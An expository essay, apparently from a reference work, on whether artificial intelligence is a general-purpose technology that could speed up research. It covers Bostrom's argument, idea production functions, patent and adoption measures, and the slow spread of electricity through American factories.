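# Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology and the acceleration of research

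## The argument and the terms it uses

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors of an economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention in those sectors. Electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be another, but unlike them it might do research itself, and research produces new technology. If machines did research better than people, technology in general might improve faster. Growth economists and AI researchers give very different estimates of how large this effect would be.

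### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a short early statement of the case for a large effect in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), an essay that the journal *Futures* published in 2003. He calls AI a "true general-purpose technology" because it has applications in a very wide range of other fields. He then singles out scientific and technological research, with philosophical thinking added in brackets, and claims that machines cleverer than humans will do it more effectively. Hence, he concludes, "overall technological progress will be rapid". The argument takes him four sentences. Its premises are these:

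1. AI applies to a very wide range of fields.
2. Machines cleverer than humans do research, philosophy included, more effectively than humans do.
3. More effective research makes progress as a whole faster.

Bostrom states the first and second premises but not the third. The third can be false, though it sounds like a truism and is easy to supply without noticing. Suppose that machines double what a given research budget yields, but each further discovery comes to cost twice as much over the same years. Research is then more effective than it would have been without the machines, but progress is no faster than before. Or suppose that machines speed up the desk work in drug development, but clinical trials take as long as ever. In both cases the first two premises are true and the conclusion is false.

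The conclusion is also vague about speed, since "rapid" could mean twice the present pace or a thousand times it. Bostrom goes further in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, predicting that superintelligence (a machine intellect far beyond any human one) would bring "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields". That claim needs a much stronger third premise than the one in the list.

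In the 2000 essay, Bostrom also points out that an AI is software, so once one exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. He reckons that if computing speed goes on doubling every two years, machines that start level with humans will think more than a hundred times faster within fourteen years (seven doublings make 128). So "more effectively" covers numbers and speed as well as cleverness. He adds that economists might count such machines as labour rather than capital. Unlike a microscope, which a human has to use, a machine researcher, meaning an AI system that carries out research tasks itself, adds to the research workforce.

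Steve Fuller, one of the commentators whom *Futures* invited to respond, challenged the second premise. He doubted that machines' problem-solving methods would cope with genuinely new problems. Bostrom answered in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that engineers could build the machines by working out how the human brain operates and copying it. Such machines, he argued, would have every method that humans have, plus any others discovered along the way. This is a fair answer for machines built that way, but developers instead made the leading systems of 2026 by training large networks on text and other data. For these systems, the second premise has to rest on how they perform in research.

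Bostrom adds one caveat to his account of machines that design better machines. AI research may run into diminishing returns, with each improvement taking more work once people or machines have made the easy ones. He sees no clear way of predicting whether this will happen, and he raises the possibility only for research on AI itself. The largest gap in his argument is that he doesn't explain why easy improvements would run out in AI design but not in pharmacology or materials science. If they run out there too, the third premise is doubtful.

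### Measuring technology and research

Economists have tried to measure the link between research and progress, and they usually represent the level of technology by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's output grows by 3 percent in a year while its labour and capital, taken together, grow by 2 percent, total factor productivity grows by about 1 percent. Economists credit that growth to better technology. But the measure includes all output growth that labour and capital don't account for, so it also rises for other reasons, such as workers moving from badly run firms to well-run ones.

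The input is research effort, written S, which is the amount of work that people or machines put into research. The simplest measure is a head count of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses a better measure, dividing spending on research by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers that the money could hire. Less able researchers count for less in this measure because they earn less.

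Research productivity is progress per unit of research effort. If a million researchers deliver 1 percent growth in total factor productivity, and a generation later two million deliver the same 1 percent, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues find such a decline nearly everywhere they look. This decline is what people mean when they say ideas are becoming harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues count any advance that raises productivity by a fixed percentage as one idea, so raising a crop's yield from 1 tonne per hectare to 1.01 counts the same as raising it from 10 tonnes to 10.1. Research productivity measured this way can therefore fall even if scientists are adding as much in absolute terms as they ever did. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

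### A higher level and a higher growth rate

AI may raise the level of technology, which then grows at its old rate, or it may raise the growth rate itself. Much confusion about AI and progress comes from treating these two effects as one. The table shows four invented paths for an index of technology that starts at 100.

| Path | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
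| Growth of 2% a year throughout | 122 | 149 | 269 |
| A one-off gain of 20% in the first decade, on top of 2% a year | 146 | 178 | 323 |
| Growth of 3% a year throughout | 134 | 181 | 438 |
| Growth of 2% in the first year, rising by 0.1 points every year | 127 | 179 | 878 |

The lower three paths are too close to tell apart from the year-20 figures alone, but they differ widely by year 50. The bottom row shows explosive growth, in the sense that the growth rate keeps rising.

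Some authors instead use the phrase for growth above a threshold. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) apply it to any year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent. A large one-off gain would meet this definition if it arrived quickly enough, and they include a burst of rapid automation, possibly temporary, among the ways to meet it. A temporary burst would not fit the stricter meaning, because growth would fall back afterwards.

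Real forecasts show the same difficulty as the table. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In one version, income becomes infinite in finite time. In another, humans keep a few tasks for ever and growth falls back to a slow rate. Income per person is much the same in both for the first 75 years. In their baseline, output is only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060, even though growth speeds up throughout. They call these numbers very preliminary.

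### The idea production function

Whether more research changes the level of technology or its growth rate depends on how new knowledge builds on old. Economists express this with an idea production function, a formula that maps research effort and existing knowledge to new knowledge. The version that most of the debate uses goes back to Charles Jones, an economist now at Stanford, who modified an earlier model by Paul Romer in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

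dA/dt = a S^λ A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it. S is research effort. The constant a only sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 1, doubling the research effort doubles the new knowledge. At λ = 0.75, a value that Bloom and colleagues try as a check on their results, doubling the effort gives about 1.7 times as much, because some of the extra researchers make discoveries that others were about to make anyway.

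The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect present research. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, uses one image for positive φ and another for negative φ. When φ is above zero, researchers stand on the shoulders of their predecessors, and a larger stock of knowledge makes each of them more productive. When φ is below zero, they are like anglers at a pond that others have already fished, and each new discovery takes longer. Both effects surely operate, and φ measures their net effect.

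Whenever φ is below 1, a constant research effort produces a falling growth rate. This is true even when φ is above 0, where past discoveries help each generation of researchers find more than the last. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the stock of knowledge quadruples. Each researcher now adds twice as much as before, but to a stock four times the size, so with the same number of researchers the growth rate halves.

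Two results that bear on the third premise follow. If φ is below 1, a one-off increase in research effort speeds up growth for a while, but growth then drifts back to its old rate, leaving technology at a higher level. A permanent increase in effort raises the growth rate for good only when φ equals 1, as in Romer's original model.

How much higher the level ends up depends on the ratio λ/(1 − φ). Erdil and Besiroglu, drawing on the later published work of Bloom and colleagues, put the ratio at about 0.32 for the United States economy. (Their φ is 1 − φ here.) At that value, permanently doubling research effort would eventually leave total factor productivity about 25 percent above where it would otherwise have been. A hundredfold increase would leave it a little over four times as high, which would be an enormous change but far less than a hundredfold gain in technology.

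The second result concerns research effort that keeps growing. Long-run growth in A then equals the growth rate of S multiplied by the same ratio. With effort growing at 4 percent a year, total factor productivity grows at about 1.3 percent; with effort growing at 40 percent, it would grow at about 13 percent. In Jones's model the researchers are human, so the growth of S ultimately depends on population growth. Machine researchers would remove that dependence, since people can build more of them by investing in hardware. Bostrom's remark about cheap copies matters more here than his remark about cleverness, because a single generation of cleverer researchers gives a one-off gain, whereas a research workforce that multiplies every year gives sustained fast growth for as long as the multiplying lasts and the formula holds. Nobody has observed an economy in which S grew at 40 percent a year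 for decades, so the formula might not hold at that rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the modern version of Bostrom's inference in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that world research effort is growing by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They argue that once AI cognitive labour rivals the human total, research effort will grow far faster than it ever has, and a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen in less than ten years.

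### Three meanings of "rate of progress"

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" very broadly, to cover new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. Jones and Tonetti forecast output. The two pairs arrive at different numbers partly because they are predicting different quantities.

"Rate of progress" can mean the rate at which researchers make discoveries, such as theorems, mechanisms of disease and new materials. It can also mean the rate at which new capabilities become available to the people who would use them, such as a treatment that a doctor can prescribe. Or it can mean economic growth, whether in total factor productivity or income per person.

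Capabilities lag behind discoveries whenever there is a slow step between the two. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on emergency authorisation almost a month after the companies announced the final trial results, possibly because its rules require at least 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect discovery to speed up more in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, like particle physics. An average over all fields would hide most of this variation.

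Capabilities can even improve enormously without economic growth speeding up. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people in the 1970s had access to. Over the same half-century, income per person in the United States kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year, as it had since the 1870s. A forecaster in 1970 who foresaw the progress in computing and therefore predicted an economic boom would have been wrong about the boom.

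Growth figures can also understate progress, because national accounts value only what people buy and sell. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) raises the prospect that AI-based research might give people several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than anything in the output figures. A solved problem in philosophy might never appear in those figures. Bostrom's conclusion is about technological progress, so it is closest to the second meaning. Evidence about growth bears on it only indirectly, and a count of new theorems does not settle it either.

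### Where the disagreements lie

The dispute over whether AI is comparable to electricity or is merely very useful software concerns the first premise. Fuller's doubt about new problems concerns the second, as do arguments over what present systems have contributed to science. The disagreement between economists and AI researchers is mostly about the third. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes this disagreement largely to bottlenecks, which are tasks that limit the whole process because other tasks cannot make up for them. Charles Jones calls them "weak links". He grants that automating intelligence may well accelerate growth, but expects weak links to delay most of the gain until machines can do nearly everything. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can run away despite bottlenecks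 if automation advances fast enough. Two people can therefore agree about how intelligent machines will become and still disagree about how much the tasks not yet automated will limit progress.

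## What makes a technology general-purpose

Bostrom's first premise is that AI applies to a very wide range of fields. Screws are also used in many fields, but few people would expect better screws to speed up science. Economists call a technology general-purpose only if it is widely used and also meets further conditions, which connect it to invention.

### The three criteria

Most later work uses the criteria that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They complained that growth models had no way to tell the microprocessor from "yet another electronic gadget". Their answer was that a handful of technologies matter far more than the rest in any period, and that these have three properties:

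- Many sectors use the technology as an input.
- It has room to improve, and people keep improving it.
- Each improvement makes invention more profitable in the sectors that use it, and invention in those sectors makes further improvement more profitable. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this innovational complementarity.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that a technology's wide use depends on a generic function that is part of many different jobs. The steam engine and later the electric motor supplied continuous rotary motion, and electronic circuits supply binary logic. It was not obvious beforehand how widely either function would apply. Sewing and polishing were done by hand, and hardly anyone thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a kind of computing. Falling prices drove much of the spread. A kilobit of computer memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than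 a cent by the time Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were writing, and each fall in price made it worth replacing more gears and valves with circuits.

A hypothetical example illustrates innovational complementarity. Suppose a washing machine maker could design an electronic controller for $1 million, but at current chip prices the controller would earn only $800,000, so the firm shelves the project. Then chip prices halve, expected earnings rise to $1.3 million, and the firm goes ahead. It now buys chips in bulk, which gives the chip maker a reason to pay for the next improvement, and that improvement makes a shelved project in another industry profitable.

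The loop runs more slowly than it could because the chip maker and the washing-machine firm each earn only part of what their improvements are worth to others. Both therefore invest less than would be best for the economy as a whole. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect "too little, too late" innovation on both sides if the firms deal with each other only as buyer and seller. So a technology can meet all three criteria while much of the invention it makes possible never happens.

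### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Electricity is the clearest case. Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of installed horsepower in the United States at the start of the twentieth century and over 80 percent by 1930. They also let engineers redesign factories. Computers also qualify. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compare the two technologies in the American economy and conclude that electrification was more broadly adopted, while information technology seems more "revolutionary" technically.

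Steam qualifies as a general-purpose technology, but it was slow to affect growth. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, applies to steam the methods economists use to measure the effect of computers on growth. Crafts finds that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's engine, once high-pressure steam had arrived. Even then, its contribution to annual growth was modest compared with that of computing. Continued improvement, the second criterion, mattered more than the original invention.

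The railway is harder to classify because it does one job. It doesn't qualify if a general-purpose technology must have *many uses* across the economy, but if the technology need only be *widely used*, the railway qualifies, along with the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2016) offer both definitions in their defence of the concept, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, and prefer the looser one.

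They also count the laser, which is used in astronomy, shops and hospitals and made new things possible. Yet the laser caused no upheaval in the wider economy. They explain that it fitted into existing ways of working, so firms did not have to reorganise around it. Jovanovic and Rousseau would have to exclude it, since they require a general-purpose technology to have a long-lasting effect on the whole economy. Like the advances in computing that Jones describes, the laser gave people new capabilities but had little visible effect on the growth figures.

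### Does the category add anything?

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the category is loose. Bekar and colleagues quote him contrasting the cotton gin, which had one purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, with the felt-tip pen, which has many purposes but hardly matters. He also doubts that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to justify one label.

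Bekar and colleagues reply that a general-purpose technology must have no close substitutes, which rules out the pen. This is one of six characteristics on their list, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg do not require it. A simpler answer is that the pen fails the third criterion, since better felt-tip pens have led to few other inventions. As for the cotton gin, the theory does not require a technology to be general-purpose to have large effects. Bekar and colleagues also point out that economists find the concepts of monopoly and oligopoly useful even though no sharp line divides them.

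Published lists of general-purpose technologies look odd. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives sixteen examples, adapted from a 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. They range from the domestication of plants to the internet, and include writing, the waterwheel, the factory system and lean production. The list includes the railway but not the laser, though Bekar and colleagues add the laser in their later review. Other scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution. The category is so broad that belonging to it is very little help in predicting how large a technology's effects will be or how soon they will appear.

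On this point, Field's critics agree with him more than they appear to. Bekar and colleagues insist that effects on productivity are possible consequences of a general-purpose technology and should not be part of its definition. Some early models predicted a slowdown followed by a surge, but Bekar and colleagues attribute this to artificial assumptions, such as that only one such technology is in use at a time. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014) supports their caution. In it, Ristuccia and Solomou compared the spread of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no generalised boost to productivity. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* points out that each of these technologies brings its own benefit. Steam was a source of power, for example, and the internet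 a means of communication. Calling AI "the new electricity" therefore doesn't specify what benefit AI itself brings.

Researchers also disagree about how to test whether a technology is general-purpose. Moser and Nicholas reported in 2004 that electricity patents were less general than patents in some other fields, including chemistry, based on which later patents cited them. They concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues think this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. Many of the chemical inventions relied on electricity without citing any electrical patent, and firms did not patent much of what mattered most, such as new factory layouts. Bekar and colleagues conclude that patents can help to show that a technology is general-purpose but can never show that it isn't. This keeps electricity in the category but leaves a test that no technology can fail.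 If patent citations can miss the generality of electricity, a high score for AI should not count for much either, and a good deal of the numerical evidence about AI comes from patents.

### The invention of a method of invention

The other idea that economists apply to AI comes from hybrid corn, which Zvi Griliches described in a 1957 study as "the invention of a method of inventing". Double-cross hybridisation was a way of breeding new varieties of corn, and breeders had to apply it afresh for each locality. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, find the same pattern in the modern crop varieties that spread through developing countries, where the method was of no use to farmers until somebody built a local breeding programme.

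An invention of a method of invention makes inventing or discovering other things more productive. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, add that the important ones change which problems researchers attempt, as well as cutting the cost of existing research. Breeders concentrated on better techniques of self-fertilisation until they understood hybrids. Lenses were used to make spectacles, but also microscopes and telescopes, which opened new fields of study.

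A method of invention can be narrow. The Oncomouse, a mouse that scientists genetically engineered for research, changed biomedicine and is useless to an aerospace engineer. Cockburn and colleagues therefore treat generality and usefulness for invention as separate questions, and sort four technologies by the answers:

| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving vehicles |
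| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms for reading brain scans | Deep learning |

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, underlies most present AI. Older technologies can be classified the same way. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, is general-purpose but not a method of invention, because it created many opportunities for invention without changing how engineers invented. The compound microscope, which Baily and colleagues use as their standard example of a method of invention, has few uses outside research and testing. The computer is both, since it runs payrolls and also simulates molecules. The classification also depends on how broadly the technology is defined. Cockburn and colleagues consider optical lenses as a whole, including spectacles, and count them as general-purpose too.

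Baily and colleagues expect a method of invention to give "a sustained increase in productivity growth" by making research cheaper. In the idea production function, however, a better instrument has the same effect as a one-off increase in research effort, so the extra growth fades if φ is below 1. For growth to stay high, the instrument would have to keep improving or become a machine researcher.

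### Deep learning in papers and patents

Cockburn and colleagues looked for evidence that deep learning belongs in the bottom right of their table. They divided AI into robotics, symbolic systems (programs that follow explicit logical rules) and learning systems such as neural networks. They used a keyword search to find 95,840 publications from 1955 to 2015 that fit one of these categories, and 61 percent were about learning. They collected 13,615 American patents from 1990 to 2014 in a similar way. They reasoned that if learning was becoming general-purpose, papers about it should be moving from computer science journals into those of other fields, and faster than papers on robotics or symbolic systems.

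The study found a shift toward learning papers outside computer science, starting around 2009. The number of these papers more than doubled over seven years, reaching just under half of all AI publications. By the end of 2015, nearly two thirds of all AI papers appeared outside computer science. Learning papers increased greatly in medicine, radiology and economics relative to the other two branches of AI, but mathematics had slightly fewer learning papers than a decade before.

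The patent data give weaker support to Cockburn and colleagues' case. Robotics still had the most patents in 2014, learning patents had picked up only in the last few years of the data, and 71 percent of AI patents fell under computer hardware and software. They suggest that delays in examining patents may have hidden a later shift.

Their study is good evidence of spread, the first criterion. They didn't trace whether improvements in deep learning prompted inventions elsewhere and whether those inventions led to further improvements in deep learning, and they say that in 2018 it was probably too early to look. The study also gives little support to the claim that deep learning is a method of invention. A radiology paper that uses a neural network shows that radiologists adopted the tool, but not whether it helped them discover more.

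### What counts as an AI patent

Later work with patents faced the more basic problem of deciding what counts as AI. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) applied four definitions to American patents from 1990 to 2019. One identifies AI patents by keywords and another by the scientific papers they cite. The third is the World Intellectual Property Organization's, and the fourth is the American patent office's, which aims to capture AI inside other inventions. The keyword method identifies 54,000 patents and the patent office's method 595,000. AI made up between 3 and 17 percent of all American patents in 2019, depending on the definition. About 732,000 patents meet at least one definition, but only 1.37 percent of them, or about 10,000, meet all four.

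Hötte and colleagues then tested each set against the three criteria. For improvement, they measured how fast the number of AI patents grew, along with the number of patents citing them. For generality, they looked at how many technologies the citing patents belonged to and how long the citations took to arrive. For complementarity, they counted the technology classes examiners assigned to each AI patent.

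All four sets look consistent with a general-purpose technology, and the small keyword set shows the fastest growth and the greatest generality. But in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (2022), an earlier version of the study, the largest set had the weakest general-purpose features. This is awkward because the largest set is meant to capture AI's use in other inventions. Perhaps a broad definition includes many ordinary software patents. The trends also differ, with growth speeding up after 2000 in two of the sets and slowing in the last years of the data in the other two. A researcher could therefore report that AI invention was accelerating or slowing, depending on the definition.

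Hötte and colleagues also suggest that AI may be several technologies under one name, such as those for prediction, classification and data supply. That would not necessarily disqualify AI, because Bekar and colleagues allow a general-purpose technology to be a group of closely related technologies. They describe electricity as a bundle of dynamos, transformers and transmission lines.

### Generative AI

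The patent data stop in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI, which produces text, images, code and the like, is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. They cite "suggestive evidence" in the abstract and "strong evidence" in the conclusion, but the stronger phrase refers only to its *potential* to be both. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general.

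Estimates of how widely AI is used vary with who is surveyed. Baily and colleagues cite a representative survey by the US Census Bureau in which about 17 percent of firms used AI in March 2026, and a McKinsey survey, weighted towards large corporations, in which 88 percent did in November 2025. Half of American workers told Gallup at the end of 2025 that they had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it daily.

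Job advertisements offer another measure, which Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used in 2023 to compare machine learning with other emerging technologies. In Lightcast data cited by Baily and colleagues, 31 percent of postings in the information sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, up from 10 percent in 2021. The average across all sectors was 7 percent. AI use therefore looks concentrated in one sector rather than widespread like the use of electricity, though job postings may understate the use of a mature technology because employers rarely list skills they take for granted.

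Improvement is the easiest criterion for AI to satisfy. AI runs on graphics processors, and one that sold for $299 in 2024 was about fifty times as fast as one that sold for $349 in 2007. Developers have also found ways to train and run models with less computation.

The evidence that generative AI prompts invention in other sectors is weaker. Baily and colleagues cite ChatGPT, coding assistants, autonomous software agents, and tools for connecting AI models to robots. Most of these are software that AI companies or closely related companies built on top of AI models, and ChatGPT is arguably an improvement to the core technology rather than an invention in a sector that uses it. Stronger evidence would be new designs in, say, construction or farming that became worth developing only because AI improved. Bresnahan, who helped to devise the criteria, observed in 2024 that firms had mostly adopted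 earlier forms of AI where using it required little further invention, such as in companies that had been digital from the start. If generative AI follows the same course, it could become very common without setting off a feedback loop like the one between chip makers and washing-machine makers.

Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is a method of invention by pointing to its uses. It can fill gaps in imperfect telescope images, extract opinions from large bodies of text, simulate drugs or materials before anyone makes them, and draft grant applications. They say it is an open question whether the drafting saves time once somebody has checked the result.

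They also offer three indicators. American patents related to AI rose by about half between 2018 and 2019 and stayed at that level. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI near words such as "research" or "discover" in conference calls. Scientists use Anthropic's Claude models far more than their share of employment would predict, almost as intensively as programmers do. The patents measure research *on* AI more than research *with* it, and the jump came before ChatGPT. The conference calls measure only what companies say. The Claude data are the only ones that cover what researchers do, and they measure use but not its results.

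Baily and colleagues themselves identify a possible limit. AI researchers disagree about whether these models form an internal picture of how the world works or rely on a large collection of rules of thumb. A model that relies on rules of thumb might be excellent at filling gaps in data but could not state a new fundamental law. It would still be a method of invention, like the microscope, but a more limited one than Bostrom had in mind.

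### Wide use and general intelligence

"General" in "general-purpose" describes how widely people use a technology, whereas in "general intelligence" it describes what a single system can do. Electricity is a general-purpose technology but has no intelligence. The technique behind the advances that Cockburn and colleagues studied in 2018 was general, but they stated that the advances themselves were not general problem solvers. Each applied to a fairly narrow problem, such as recognising faces or playing Go, and needed a lot of human planning.

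A machine could also have general intelligence without being a general-purpose technology. If it could do any intellectual job but cost ten times as much as a person, few customers would buy it. Bekar and colleagues describe hydrogen fuel cells similarly: they have many characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but nobody has yet made them efficient enough to spread.

The same large language model can write code, summarise a contract and suggest an experiment, but these models' abilities are now broader than their use. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers sorted millions of Claude conversations by occupation. Occupations covering almost 88 percent of American employment had a share of the conversations that was roughly equal to or lower than their share of jobs.

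Bostrom moves from one meaning to the other between his first premise and his second. The first premise is well supported, at least for wide use and continuing improvement, and it does not require highly intelligent machines. A collection of narrow tools, each as specialised as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, could make research more productive in dozens of fields while people still chose the problems and ran the experiments. But the case for a very large acceleration depends on machine researchers that can carry a project through its many different steps, and neither patent counts nor adoption surveys measure whether any system can do this.

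## How a general-purpose technology spreads from field to field

AI could meet every criterion for a general-purpose technology and still take decades to change most of the fields that use it, as electricity did. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but American factories got most of the benefit in the 1920s. Anyone who expects AI to speed up research in many fields at once needs to consider whether it will spread faster than electricity did, which depends on what caused the earlier delays.

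### Why each side waits for the other

The early electricity business had a feedback loop like the one between the chip maker and the washing-machine firm. The Edison Electric Light Company sold power for lighting, which customers wanted at night, so its generators had spare capacity during the day. Devine recounts in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) that the company therefore encouraged factories to buy motors, which it could power during the day at little extra cost.

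The loop can also fail to start. Suppose a power company could cut its price by a third by building one large station, but needed fifty factories as customers to pay for it. Converting to electricity would cost each factory $15,000 and earn it $20,000 at the lower price, but only $12,000 at the present price. No factory converts until the price falls, and the company does not build until the factories sign up. The company and the factories would all gain if they acted together, but any one of them that acted first would lose money.

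Copying also discourages firms from being the first to experiment. A manufacturer that works out how to arrange an electrified factory pays for all the failed attempts, and its rivals can copy the arrangement that works. Henry Ford, however, did not mind being copied. He openly promoted the details of his assembly line, and the method spread through American industry in the 1920s.

One way around this problem is for a single firm to both make the technology and apply it. General Electric made motors and installed 43 of them in its own plant at Schenectady, New York, to drive groups of machines. In 1893 it proposed a similar system to a textile mill in South Carolina and won the contract with the most expensive bid. AI developers do much the same when they build coding assistants on their own models. But General Electric could not redesign every customer's factory, and customers did most of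 the adapting themselves.

### Electric power in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and it took roughly two more decades to reach half. Electric motors spread through factories at about the same pace.

The table shows Devine's figures for electricity's share of factory power alongside the growth in output calculated from the productivity indexes he reprints.

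| Decade | Electricity's share of factory power at the end | Growth in output per hour of work | Growth in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 5% | 15% | −10% |
| 1899–1909 | 25% | 14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 53% | 12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | 72% | +52% |

Electricity's share rose by 28 points in the 1910s and by 25 points in the 1920s. Yet output per hour grew by only 12 percent in the 1910s, compared with 72 percent in the 1920s. How factories used their motors explains much more of this difference than how many motors they had.

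A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned a steel shaft that ran along the ceiling for the length of the building, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order the work required.

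Manufacturers first used electric motors to turn their existing shafts. Small workshops could often save money this way by buying electricity from a central station, because a small steam engine burned several times as much coal per unit of power as a large one. Printers and clothing makers also valued clean and steady power, and printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all factory motor capacity in 1889. Large factories already had efficient steam engines, so they had less to gain. But a printer who replaced his steam engine with a motor still had the shafts, the belts and the old layout.

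In the next arrangement, group drive, several motors each turned a shorter shaft that powered one group of machines. The owner could shut down one department without stopping the others. The third arrangement, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Engineers could then place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the factory faster and with less backtracking. Buildings also became cheaper because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts and the factory could occupy a single storey.

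Most of these gains required a new building, and for decades it did not pay to scrap a sound steam-powered factory to get them. David considers this the main reason for the delay. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, also point to the price of power, which did not fall substantially in real terms until after 1914–17. By then state regulation had largely freed the utilities from town governments, and investors had paid for large regional networks. When firms built new plants in the favourable conditions of the 1920s, they could design them for unit drive. Some older factories kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

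Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright describe this using the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that works like yeast, making the whole loaf rise, and growth that comes up in scattered places, like mushrooms. The growth of the 1920s looked like yeast, as one would expect if many industries were benefiting from the same technology.

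The labor market also changed. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. War and then legislation ended this mass immigration, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to electricity and these labor market changes together, and they call a narrowly technological explanation inadequate.

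Their best evidence that electricity mattered is that industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, a relationship that became stronger during the 1920s. This is still a correlation, and Ristuccia and Solomou's comparison of five countries gives reason not to expect a surge in productivity wherever factories install motors. The American case shows how long the investments that go with a useful technology can take, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the eventual gain.

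### Steam and the computer

American factories got their first electric motors in 1883, about forty years before the productivity surge of the 1920s. The delay was longer for steam, about a hundred years by Crafts's estimates.

David's 1990 paper responded to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 might have said the same about dynamos. He compared the memory chip and the microprocessor of 1969–70 with the first electric lamps and power stations, which put computing in 1990 roughly where electricity had been in 1900. Productivity growth then picked up sooner than the comparison suggested, about 25 years after the microprocessor. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s and a full percentage point faster in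 1995–98, but growth was slow again by the 2010s.

The delays of 100, 40 and 25 years suggest that newer technologies may be spreading faster, but three cases with debatable starting dates are not enough to establish a trend that could be extended to AI. Businesses were buying computers in the 1950s, for example, and measured from then, the computer's delay was as long as electricity's. Jovanovic and Rousseau also find that the slowdown in productivity growth was worse in the computer era than in the electrical one.

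### The productivity J-curve

Productivity may even fall while a technology is spreading. Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994), built a model in which each new general-purpose technology brings two phases. In the first, people invest in the inputs the technology needs, and output grows slowly or declines. The second phase, when growth starts in earnest, begins only once enough of these inputs exist.

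*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that some of this early weakness is a measurement error. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology buys equipment, which national accountants count as investment. It also trains staff, rewrites software and redesigns its procedures. This work creates assets that last for years, but the accounts largely omit these assets.

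Suppose a firm has a hundred employees whose true productivity rises by 2 percent a year, and it sells 100 units of output in year 1. In year 2, ten employees redesign the firm's procedures around a new technology while the other ninety produce 91.8 units. The redesign is worth another 10.2 units, but the firm's accounts don't include it. In year 3, the ten employees go back to making goods, and the redesign adds one unit a year to output from then on.

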